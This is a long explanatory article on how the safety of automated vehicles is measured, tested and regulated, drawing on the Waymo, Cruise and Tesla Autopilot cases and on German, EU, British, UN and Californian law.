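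As with hard braking on buses, supporters can reply that most people both ride and walk. That reply is weaker for children, who have no say and spend more time outside cars than in robotaxis, and for road workers, whose jobs put them beside traffic. A better reply is that delaying deployment also imposes risk on people who never agreed to it, including pedestrians killed by drunk drivers. The Governors Highway Safety Association makes a similar point in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, where it objects to expecting flawless machines while quietly accepting the human record. Streetsblog NYC (2026), however, considers "safer than humans" far too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers does not make a car safe.

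More traffic could also cancel the benefit. Waymo's figures do not support its reply that it would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause more crashes overall. Robotaxis that replaced only human-driven cars could drive more than five times as far as those cars did before injuries rose (1 ÷ 0.18 = 5.6), but even a small increase in traffic could add injuries if robotaxis replaced walking or bus journeys.

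The evidence favours deploying Waymo's cars on ordinary city streets, because injuries to pedestrians and cyclists have fallen along with the total. The argument is much weaker for freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison, and for companies that don't publish their mileage. A city could also allow the cars but keep them away from school buses at the start and end of the school day until they reliably stop for the buses, and it would lose very little of the overall benefit.

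### Testing judgement before a crash

Scenario tests put a system in a chosen situation, on a track or in simulation, and check what it does. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one human driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Such tests endanger nobody, and engineers can repeat them after each update.

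Crashes that people caused are a poor guide to mistakes that only software would make. No human driver would pass a school bus because of a rule against obstructing it. A test that ends once the car has stopped for the bus would also miss this fault, because Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on. A test of the software alone can't show that a remote assistant will give the wrong answer.

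By the same calculation as for deaths, a car must pass about 3,000 tests in a row before engineers can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 tests. They can easily run that many in simulation, but the result applies to the road only if the simulated situations resemble real ones in kind and frequency.

*TeraSim* (2025) tests driving systems in simulated continuous traffic with many kinds of behaviour. It estimates that the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system, would have 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The planner received perfect information about its surroundings, so the test could reveal bad planning but not failures to detect pedestrians. The estimate also depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

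Comparing a system with a model driver sets a higher standard than comparing it with the average human. Waymo's model represents a sober driver who is watching the hazard, and it produced the 14 mph estimate in the Santa Monica case. Analysts reconstruct a conflict, simulate the model driver in the car at the same speed, and calculate when it would brake and how hard it would hit.

Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s, which can brake at 8 m/s². Software that reacts in 0.3 seconds travels 4.2 metres before braking and stops in time. A driver who needs one second has only 6 metres left to brake, and hits the pedestrian at:

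√(14² − 2 × 8 × 6) = 10 m/s

The software clearly does better in this comparison. But both sides start at the same speed, so the comparison can't detect a careless approach, as the Santa Monica case showed. It also can't give a crash rate, since nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive.

In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2021) propose that tests of whether a driverless car can follow the rules of the road should also test its common sense. They note that people who pass a driving test are presumed to have enough common sense for situations the test left out, and that driverless cars have not earned the same trust. The new tests would keep the idea behind trolley cases, which is to learn about a driver from a hard situation, but drop the certain deaths and forced choices.

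An examiner could check whether a self-driving car slows when a ball rolls out between two parked cars, before any child appears. No collision is imminent, and a car that reacts only to visible people would not slow down, but a sensible driver expects a child to follow. Similar tests could check whether the car treats an empty lane behind cones as dangerous, or whether it waits behind a van without blocking an ambulance.

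A test of common sense requires somebody to decide what counts as common sense, and drivers in Boston and Munich may disagree about when to squeeze past a van. Developers could also train their software on the published tests, so examiners would need to keep some situations secret and change them often. Even then, a car could pass by slowing for a hundred different balls and still not slow for a child's scooter lying at the kerb.

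## Why do errors cost more once a system is in service?

If a simulated car fails to slow for a rolling ball, the developer can change the software and run the test again. On a public street, the same failure can injure a child, and every other car with that software may repeat it. The company can also be sued or lose its permit.

### One fault in every car

Cars that share software can all fail together, which makes a fault more disruptive even when the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose that 1,000 human drivers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling at a junction on any evening. On average one of them stalls, and traffic keeps moving. Suppose instead that 1,000 robotaxis share a fault, and the conditions that trigger it arise on one evening in 1,000. The average is still one stalled car an evening, but all 1,000 stall at once about once every three years.

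On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote assistance before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stood waiting in streets that were already jammed.

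Invented numbers show how such a backlog grows. Suppose that 1,000 cars are on the road and remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute. If each car asks once every 30 minutes, about 33 requests arrive each minute and the cars hardly wait. In a power cut, each moving car might ask once every five minutes. With all 1,000 cars moving, that would be 200 requests a minute, so a queue forms. It stops growing only when 500 cars are left moving, because they send 100 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer:

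share of cars waiting = 1 − (requests answered per minute × minutes between requests) ÷ number of cars

1 − (100 × 5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.5

Half the fleet is then stopped at any moment, and each car waits five minutes for an answer, although no car has broken down. The real delays may have been worse than such a formula predicts. Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car could get its answer and still be unable to move.

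City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The same car may have stopped several times, although some accounts describe these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, published by the county's transport authority (SFCTA), lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. Waymos also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

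Emergency staff had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

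Waymo suspended the service, then changed its software so that the whole fleet can receive alerts about a regional power cut. The cars can now cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting approval. The company also changed its staffing for major incidents and gave hotline staff more training. At a city hearing in March 2026, however, its representatives would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many extra staff the company had hired. They also did not commit to connecting the fire department's "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software.

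The update removes one reason for thousands of cars to request help at once, but other events can still stop many cars together. KQED reported that Waymos disrupted traffic again during the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that the mayor wrote a letter calling for tighter state rules. In April, more than a hundred Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods*.

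Rare errors also happen regularly in a large fleet. Waymo told SFist (2026) that its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. If they made a dangerous mistake once in every 100,000 passes, one would happen about every ten days.

Shared software has the advantage of spreading corrections as well as faults. Waymo can send new instructions to all its cars, but nobody could teach every driver in San Francisco overnight what to do when a traffic light is out.

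### People who never ordered a ride

A passenger who dislikes a robotaxi's driving can take a bus next time, and the company loses a fare. The patient whose ambulance got stuck behind a robotaxi, road workers, and the girl whom a Waymo hit in Santa Monica were not paying for a ride, so they could not respond that way. A company therefore gets little commercial warning that it is harming people outside its cars, and depends on complaints, investigators or lawsuits to find out.

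Some of the burden falls on public services. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, complained to the hearing that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". She added that a surge of 911 calls can delay help for people whose lives are in danger. Smith writes that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the development of automated vehicles.

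A city can set many of the rules for other risks on its streets, but state agencies hold most of the power to regulate Waymo in California. San Francisco's supervisors could question the company at length, but they had little power to impose terms on it.

### Repairs that do not hold

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in its NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The water swept it into a creek. The car's sensors had worked, but the car responded in a way that would have been appropriate for a large puddle.

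Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its first remedy, begun on the day of the accident, used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely, but did not change how the cars responded to a flooded road. Three weeks later, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) noted that the final remedy was still under development.

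On 20 May, another empty Waymo drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and got stuck. The Next Web reports that the street had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any warning, and Waymo relied partly on official alerts to decide when to restrict its cars. The company stopped its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had had no Waymo service since late April, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

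The Next Web calls this the failure of a software patch. More precisely, Waymo had restricted its cars to keep them out of deep water, but the restriction worked only for floods that somebody had predicted. A car that drove into deep water anyway could handle it no better than before.

Even when a remedy changes the car's behaviour, it is hard to prove that the change is an improvement. Suppose that cars with the old software drove into one in ten of the deep floods they met. Cars with the new software would have to stop at 29 floods in a row before engineers could say with 95% confidence that it was better. This is the same calculation used for deaths and scenario tests: if the new software were no better, the chance of 29 stops in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 0.05. Engineers can simulate floods or build them on a track, but only the kinds they have thought of. Until they are confident,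 the company has to suspend the service, restrict it or run cars with a known fault.

Violations also continued after Waymo's updates for school buses and road works. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two more recalls, which the company filed on 19 November 2026. One covers closed freeway lanes and still has no finished remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction where a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A test of whether a car obeys hand signals would not show how it behaves when its view of the officer is blocked.

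### The end of Cruise

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its business after a crash that a human driver had started. Its cars had already blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine in August 2023, days after California let it run a commercial service around the clock. The California State Assembly paper explains that, at the time, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. The department instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

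On 2 October, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then moved off and dragged her 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, which is usually sensible after a minor crash but dangerous when somebody is under the vehicle.

Accounts differ on what happened when Cruise met the regulators. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had paused its video before the dragging began. A law firm that Cruise hired later reported that employees had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly. The firm also found that the employees had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA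 too.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff. The table separates the costs by cause as far as possible.

| Cost | Cause |
|---|---|
| The pedestrian's further injuries from the dragging | driving error |
| Recall of 950 cars | driving error |
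| $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA | incomplete crash reports |
| $500,000 criminal fine | false report to federal investigators |
| $112,500 penalty from California's Public Utilities Commission | withheld information |
| Loss of driverless permits in California | both |
| General Motors' withdrawal | both, along with commercial reasons |

The penalties for concealment came to about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. The DMV said it suspended them because the cars were unsafe and because the company had misrepresented safety information. The driving error was serious enough to justify stopping the cars for a while, but nobody can say how much shorter the suspension would have been if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day.

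Concealment probably made it much harder for Cruise to return. Regulators depend heavily on a company's own recordings and reports, so a company that withholds one gives them reason to doubt the rest, including its evidence that a repair works. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver in California. In late 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It kept the technology to use for driver assistance in its own cars.

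### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car crossed a junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee should have been watching the road.

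In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla owes $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company's conduct rather than compensate for a loss. They make up 82% of the total. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025), and McGee had settled separately.

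As in the Cruise case, the company's statements mattered as well as the car's behavior. The plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead drivers about what the system could do. Tesla replied that the crash was entirely McGee's fault and that carmakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers.

In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (*Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, The Daily Record, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and on 9 November was still urging it to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The final cost is therefore uncertain, but Tesla has settled at least four other Autopilot cases since the trial.

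### Who gets the blame?

The Florida jury assigned most of the responsibility to the driver, which fits an earlier experiment. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical cars that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, participants blamed the one that had made it more. When both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that juries would be too lenient with companies whose cars share control with a driver, though the punitive damages in Florida do not seem lenient.

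Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado found that participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes, although the difficulty of the situation affected blame for both. In *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people can blame companies even for crashes that their cars didn't cause. When the vehicle that wasn't at fault was automated, participants paid more attention to it and more readily imagined how it might have avoided the crash.

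These results can be reconciled because the studies tested different situations. Awad and colleagues put a human and a machine in the same car, so participants could blame the human for failing to step in. The later experiments compared automated vehicles with human drivers. A robotaxi has no human driver to take two-thirds of the responsibility, so its operator should probably expect reactions closer to those in the later experiments. However, all three studies used invented stories, and a juror who has seen the evidence and heard from the family may judge differently.

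People may also demand more safety from a machine than from a human driver before they will use it. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 participants for *How safe is safe enough?* (2021). They attributed the demand partly to a general distrust of algorithms and partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average. Suppose the average driver has four crashes per million miles, and someone believes she has only two. A driverless car with three would be safer than the average driver, but she would consider it less safe than driving herself.

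In an earlier Chinese survey, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu estimated that people wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. By Waymo's own estimate, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure and already meets the standard. That average did not prevent the freeway ban, and it is unlikely to reassure people who have just seen a robotaxi drive into a creek.

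### When caution does the harm

A company that has faced the consequences of one dangerous error may make its cars too cautious. In early May 2026, shortly after the accident in San Antonio, a Waymo in Austin blocked a lane because there was water on the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble (*Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*). A car that never enters deep water will also stop for some puddles, which is the same problem as false activations on buses.

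A car that stops in a traffic lane passes danger and delay to other people, even though stopping can seem like the safe choice to the engineer who programs it. "Out of an abundance of caution", Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests that overwhelmed its staff in San Francisco. On 1 March 2026, the day before the city's hearing, a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Braking too readily also carries risks. The Assembly's paper cites research that found 58% of the automated vehicle crashes reported to California's DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal regulators investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard for no good reason.

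Smith wants the industry's definition of a safe fallback to include a minimum standard. He says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 rather than Level 4.

Regulators and courts can also be too cautious. Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal argue that the Florida verdict could stifle innovative products, according to Kang (2026), in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*. They have an interest in saying so, and a verdict that makes companies describe their systems honestly could just as well help the technology. But keeping safer cars off the road does cost something. If Waymo parked its whole fleet for a week and human drivers covered the same two million miles, its estimated injury crash rates for the two would imply this many extra injury crashes:

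(3.77 − 0.67) × 2 = 6.2

The number would be lower if some passengers walked or took the bus, and it doesn't cover freeways. Still, the number is a good reason to suspend only the kind of driving that has gone wrong. Since April 2026, California's DMV has been able to restrict a fleet's size, hours, area, road types or weather conditions without withdrawing the whole permit. In November it used that power to take Waymo's cars off the freeways while they kept carrying passengers on city streets.

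## Who is answerable, and what does the law require?

If a human driver passes a stopped school bus, the police know to fine the driver. An empty Waymo passed one in Austin in January 2026 after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The company had let the car act on that answer, and public officials had allowed the cars on the road, so the agent, the company and the officials could each blame someone else.

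Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote that accountability moves from the motorist to manufacturers and operators, and to the public bodies responsible for infrastructure, policy and law. But that list doesn't determine who compensates a victim, whom a court can punish or who must correct the fault.

Compensation is the easiest of these to arrange. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a vehicle's registered keeper there is liable even when not at fault, up to €10 million for personal injury if an automated function was driving. In Britain, insurers compensate the victims, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* explains. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to prove whether a camera, a planner or a remote worker failed. Legal systems differ much more in how they try to prevent bad decisions.

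### Germany: reasons a car may not use

The German commission included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. It banned distinctions by age or gender and put human life above property. It recognised that putting property second could have serious consequences, since damage to a road tanker might cause an oil spill, but it preferred a simple rule that engineers could program and that would work in most cases.

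The commission did not think programmers could settle in advance whether to sacrifice one life for another. German criminal law distinguishes an unlawful act from a culpable one. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may decide afterwards that he was not to blame. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) discusses a 1951 example by the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel, in which a railway official diverts a runaway goods wagon from a passenger train and the wagon kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. Kirchmair points out that this view concerns whether a court should punish one man and does not settle how lawmakers should program every car.

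The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of victims should count. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" if it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for everyone.

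Geisslinger's simulations show how demanding that condition is. Compared with the standard planner, his combined planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 81%, to people in other vehicles by 51% and to the automated car by 23%. Every group benefited, but pedestrians and cyclists, who are the most exposed, benefited most. A strict reading of the condition would rule out the planner for that reason, which is very unlikely to have been the intention.

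The commission also refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several others. It thought the answer might be different if all of them were already in imminent danger, but its members could not agree and recommended further study. Under another of its rules, people who take part in creating traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". This resembles Lawlor's rule about people on the pavement, but the commission's rule doesn't specify whether a cyclist in the next lane counts as involved.

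Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, passed by parliament in 2021, requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what might be harmed and put human life first. If every option endangers somebody's life, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

A manufacturer in Germany therefore can't program its cars to spare the young, even though Moral Machine players preferred this. It probably can't use age to predict injuries in such a case either, although an 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die in the same collision. The Munich planner already leaves age out. Treating people equally in this way makes the car underestimate the danger to frail people.

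Section 1e doesn't settle whether a car may consider how many people are at risk, because the size of a group is not a personal characteristic. It also leaves out the commission's protection for uninvolved people. Kirchmair thinks the law is an inadequate model for other countries because it avoids regulating dilemmas comprehensively. He argues that the state's duty to protect life could even require cars to minimise deaths. The larger gap is probably in ordinary traffic, where a general duty to avoid harm doesn't specify how much room a car should leave a cyclist or how long it should wait behind one.

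The Act is more precise about breaking traffic rules. If a car can continue only by breaking one, it must put itself in a safe state and suggest a manoeuvre to its Technical Supervisor. Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* explains that this supervisor must be a natural person. If a delivery van blocked the lane beside a solid line, a human would therefore decide whether the car may cross the line. The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor gives it and refuse one that would endanger someone. Such a check might have stopped the Waymo in Austin from acting on the agent's wrong answer, if the car's own software had recognised the danger.

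### The European Union: separate rules for vehicles and streets

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by a European Commission expert group, makes 20 non-binding recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. They deal with everyday risk more directly than section 1e does. The group wanted driverless cars to reduce the unequal danger that road users face, and to handle dilemmas through general principles for sharing risk. The Munich planner was an attempt to turn these ideas into a formula. The group also wanted clear duties for everyone involved and fair compensation for victims.

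The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, are binding. They ban weighing lives by personal characteristics, much as Germany does. They also forbid a vehicle to rank the lives of people outside it below those of its passengers. A manufacturer therefore could not sell a car that protects its passengers no matter who else is harmed, which is the car that participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys most wanted to ride in.

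In transport, the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies mainly to road traffic systems rather than vehicles. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. Providers of such AI must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act leaves the details for vehicles to the vehicle approval rules, and when the Commission writes new approval rules, it must bring them closer to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

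This may not help a pedestrian who waits too long at a crossing, because a signal controller that only divides up delay might not count as a safety component. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using many kinds of high-risk AI, but the Act exempts traffic management. The duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports new start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as road traffic and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

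### Britain: a careful and competent driver

British law starts with how well a vehicle drives rather than the reasons its software may use. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally" in stated places and conditions without anyone monitoring it. A vehicle drives "legally" if it does so with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

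The Act divides responsibility by task. Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer, which is generally responsible for keeping it up to the required standard. On journeys with nobody on board who is ready to drive, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. If Waymo's failures had happened under this system, the entity would have answered for the ranking of rules that led cars to pass school buses, and the operator for the backlog of requests during San Francisco's power cut.

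Some authorised cars will still have a person in the driving seat, known as the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, the UK Parliament gives that person immunity from prosecution for the way it drives. The immunity does not cover:

- driving offences after the car has asked the person to take over and the time allowed has run out
- leaving the car where it is illegally parked
- unpaid tolls
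- using the system where it isn't authorised, after deliberately tampering with the car

The person must also be fit and qualified to drive. When the car signals the person to take over, it must allow enough time for them to prepare and do so. If they don't respond, the car must deal with that safely, and if it fails to, the person keeps the immunity for what results. This is much fairer than Uber's arrangement in Tempe, where the alarm came too late for the operator to prevent the crash. The immunity would not have helped George McGee in Florida, because Autopilot required him to watch the road and so could not have passed the British test.

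The government can suspend an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, and it can do so on suspicion while it investigates. This partly answers Koopman's question about what evidence should make a company stop, although the government doesn't have to use the power. Companies can also be criminally liable if they give false safety information and somebody dies or is seriously injured, according to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

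No vehicle can receive an authorisation yet, however, so the immunity currently protects nobody. Parliament must first approve a statement of safety principles from the government. The government published a draft in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the final version should go to Parliament in 2027.

The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) requires driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, but critics still found it unambitious for a machine. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it.

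The department rejected a numerical target, mainly because British fleets will be too small to supply enough data. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. The draft instead lists ten principles, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably, which examiners can check before a vehicle enters service.

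One principle is that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This could rule out a fleet that saved passengers' lives while killing more pedestrians, but the draft doesn't define "disproportionate". Another calls for particular consideration around children, older adults and disabled people. That doesn't conflict with Germany's ban on using age, because a car that slows down near a child protects her without shifting the risk to someone else.

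### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for driverless vehicles. It adopted two texts because countries approve vehicles differently. The first is for countries such as Britain and Japan, where an authority approves a new model before sale. The British government expects this text to come into force in early 2027. The second is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries such as the United States and Canada can write into their own standards. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

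The regulation for approval authorities covers buses and lorries as well as cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its draft standard, a "competent and careful human driver", was nearly the same as Britain's. A manufacturer must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer must also have a system for managing safety and keep monitoring its vehicles in service.

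A safety case could catch some errors that a driving test would miss. To argue that its cars are safe around school buses, a company would have to explain what happens when the duty to wait conflicts with the duty to clear a path. An examiner could then question which duty the company put first. But the company writes the argument, and both it and the examiner may miss the conflict until an update exposes it. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules the beginning of a framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

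### The United States: permits, notices and recalls

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, can investigate defects and order recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. The House of Representatives passed a bill for national rules in 2017, but the Senate did not. Officials therefore examine many of the moral decisions made by American robotaxis only after something has gone wrong.

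California checks more than this before it issues a permit. Since April 2026, a company must have driven an ordinary-sized vehicle 50,000 miles with a human driver ready to take over before it can test without one. This gives the company experience but proves little about safety. Even without a single injury crash in that distance, engineers could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below:

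3.00 ÷ 50,000 = 60 injury crashes per million miles

That is about 16 times Waymo's estimate for human drivers. The new rules also let public bodies and universities run small driverless buses, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The California State Assembly paper gives a limit of 15 passengers.

Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that since 1 July, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. They could have used one for the Waymo that made an illegal U-turn in San Bruno. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), or 24 if the officer thought the driving put others in danger. The DMV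 can then request video and records of the car's speed, braking and steering.

The notices have two weaknesses. They carry no set penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose her licence. Police also don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may depend on the company to report itself. That seems too trusting after Cruise's incomplete crash reports. Police could fix this with little effort by sending the DMV a copy directly.

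Other duties respond to earlier failures. Companies must answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds, so that crews are not left on hold as they were during San Francisco's power cut. After an official emergency message, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave and avoid an area. Remote assistants need training and a driving licence, though they may work abroad. The DMV can impose restrictions like Waymo's freeway ban, and it can also require a human in the car. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has corrected the fault.

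### Which errors each approach can catch

Germany bans certain reasons for a decision, Britain and the United Nations set a standard of conduct, and the United States relies most on correcting problems after they occur. Most countries combine these approaches. The table shows how they apply to errors described earlier.

| Error | Ban on reasons | Standard of conduct | Correction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
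| The planner favours younger people in a crash | yes, if inspectors can find it | unlikely, because such crashes are so rare | only if a crash exposes it |
| A car drives too fast past a school | no | yes, before approval or in an inquiry | usually after someone is hurt |
| An update sends cars past school buses | no | only if examiners review the update | yes, after violations |
| Stalled cars overwhelm remote staff | no | yes, if the operator must plan for it | yes, after streets are blocked |
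| A fleet leaves cyclists slightly less room | no | yes, with enough data | hardly ever |

A ban on discriminating by age or other personal traits is easiest to enforce when engineers write the cost function, because an inspector can check whether it contains a term for age. A network trained on human driving has no such term, but it may still react differently to different people. Inspectors could test this in simulation by replacing one pedestrian with another of a different age or skin colour and keeping everything else the same. They would still have to decide which differences are unfair, since small children move less predictably than adults and a car should allow for that.

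The last error in the table is the hardest to catch. Nobody would issue a notice or order a recall because a car passed 1.2 metres from a cyclist instead of 1.5, yet across a fleet the difference could injure people. Regulators could require companies to report how closely their cars pass cyclists and at what speed. California's new reports don't cover passing distance, and Britain hasn't yet decided what it will measure.
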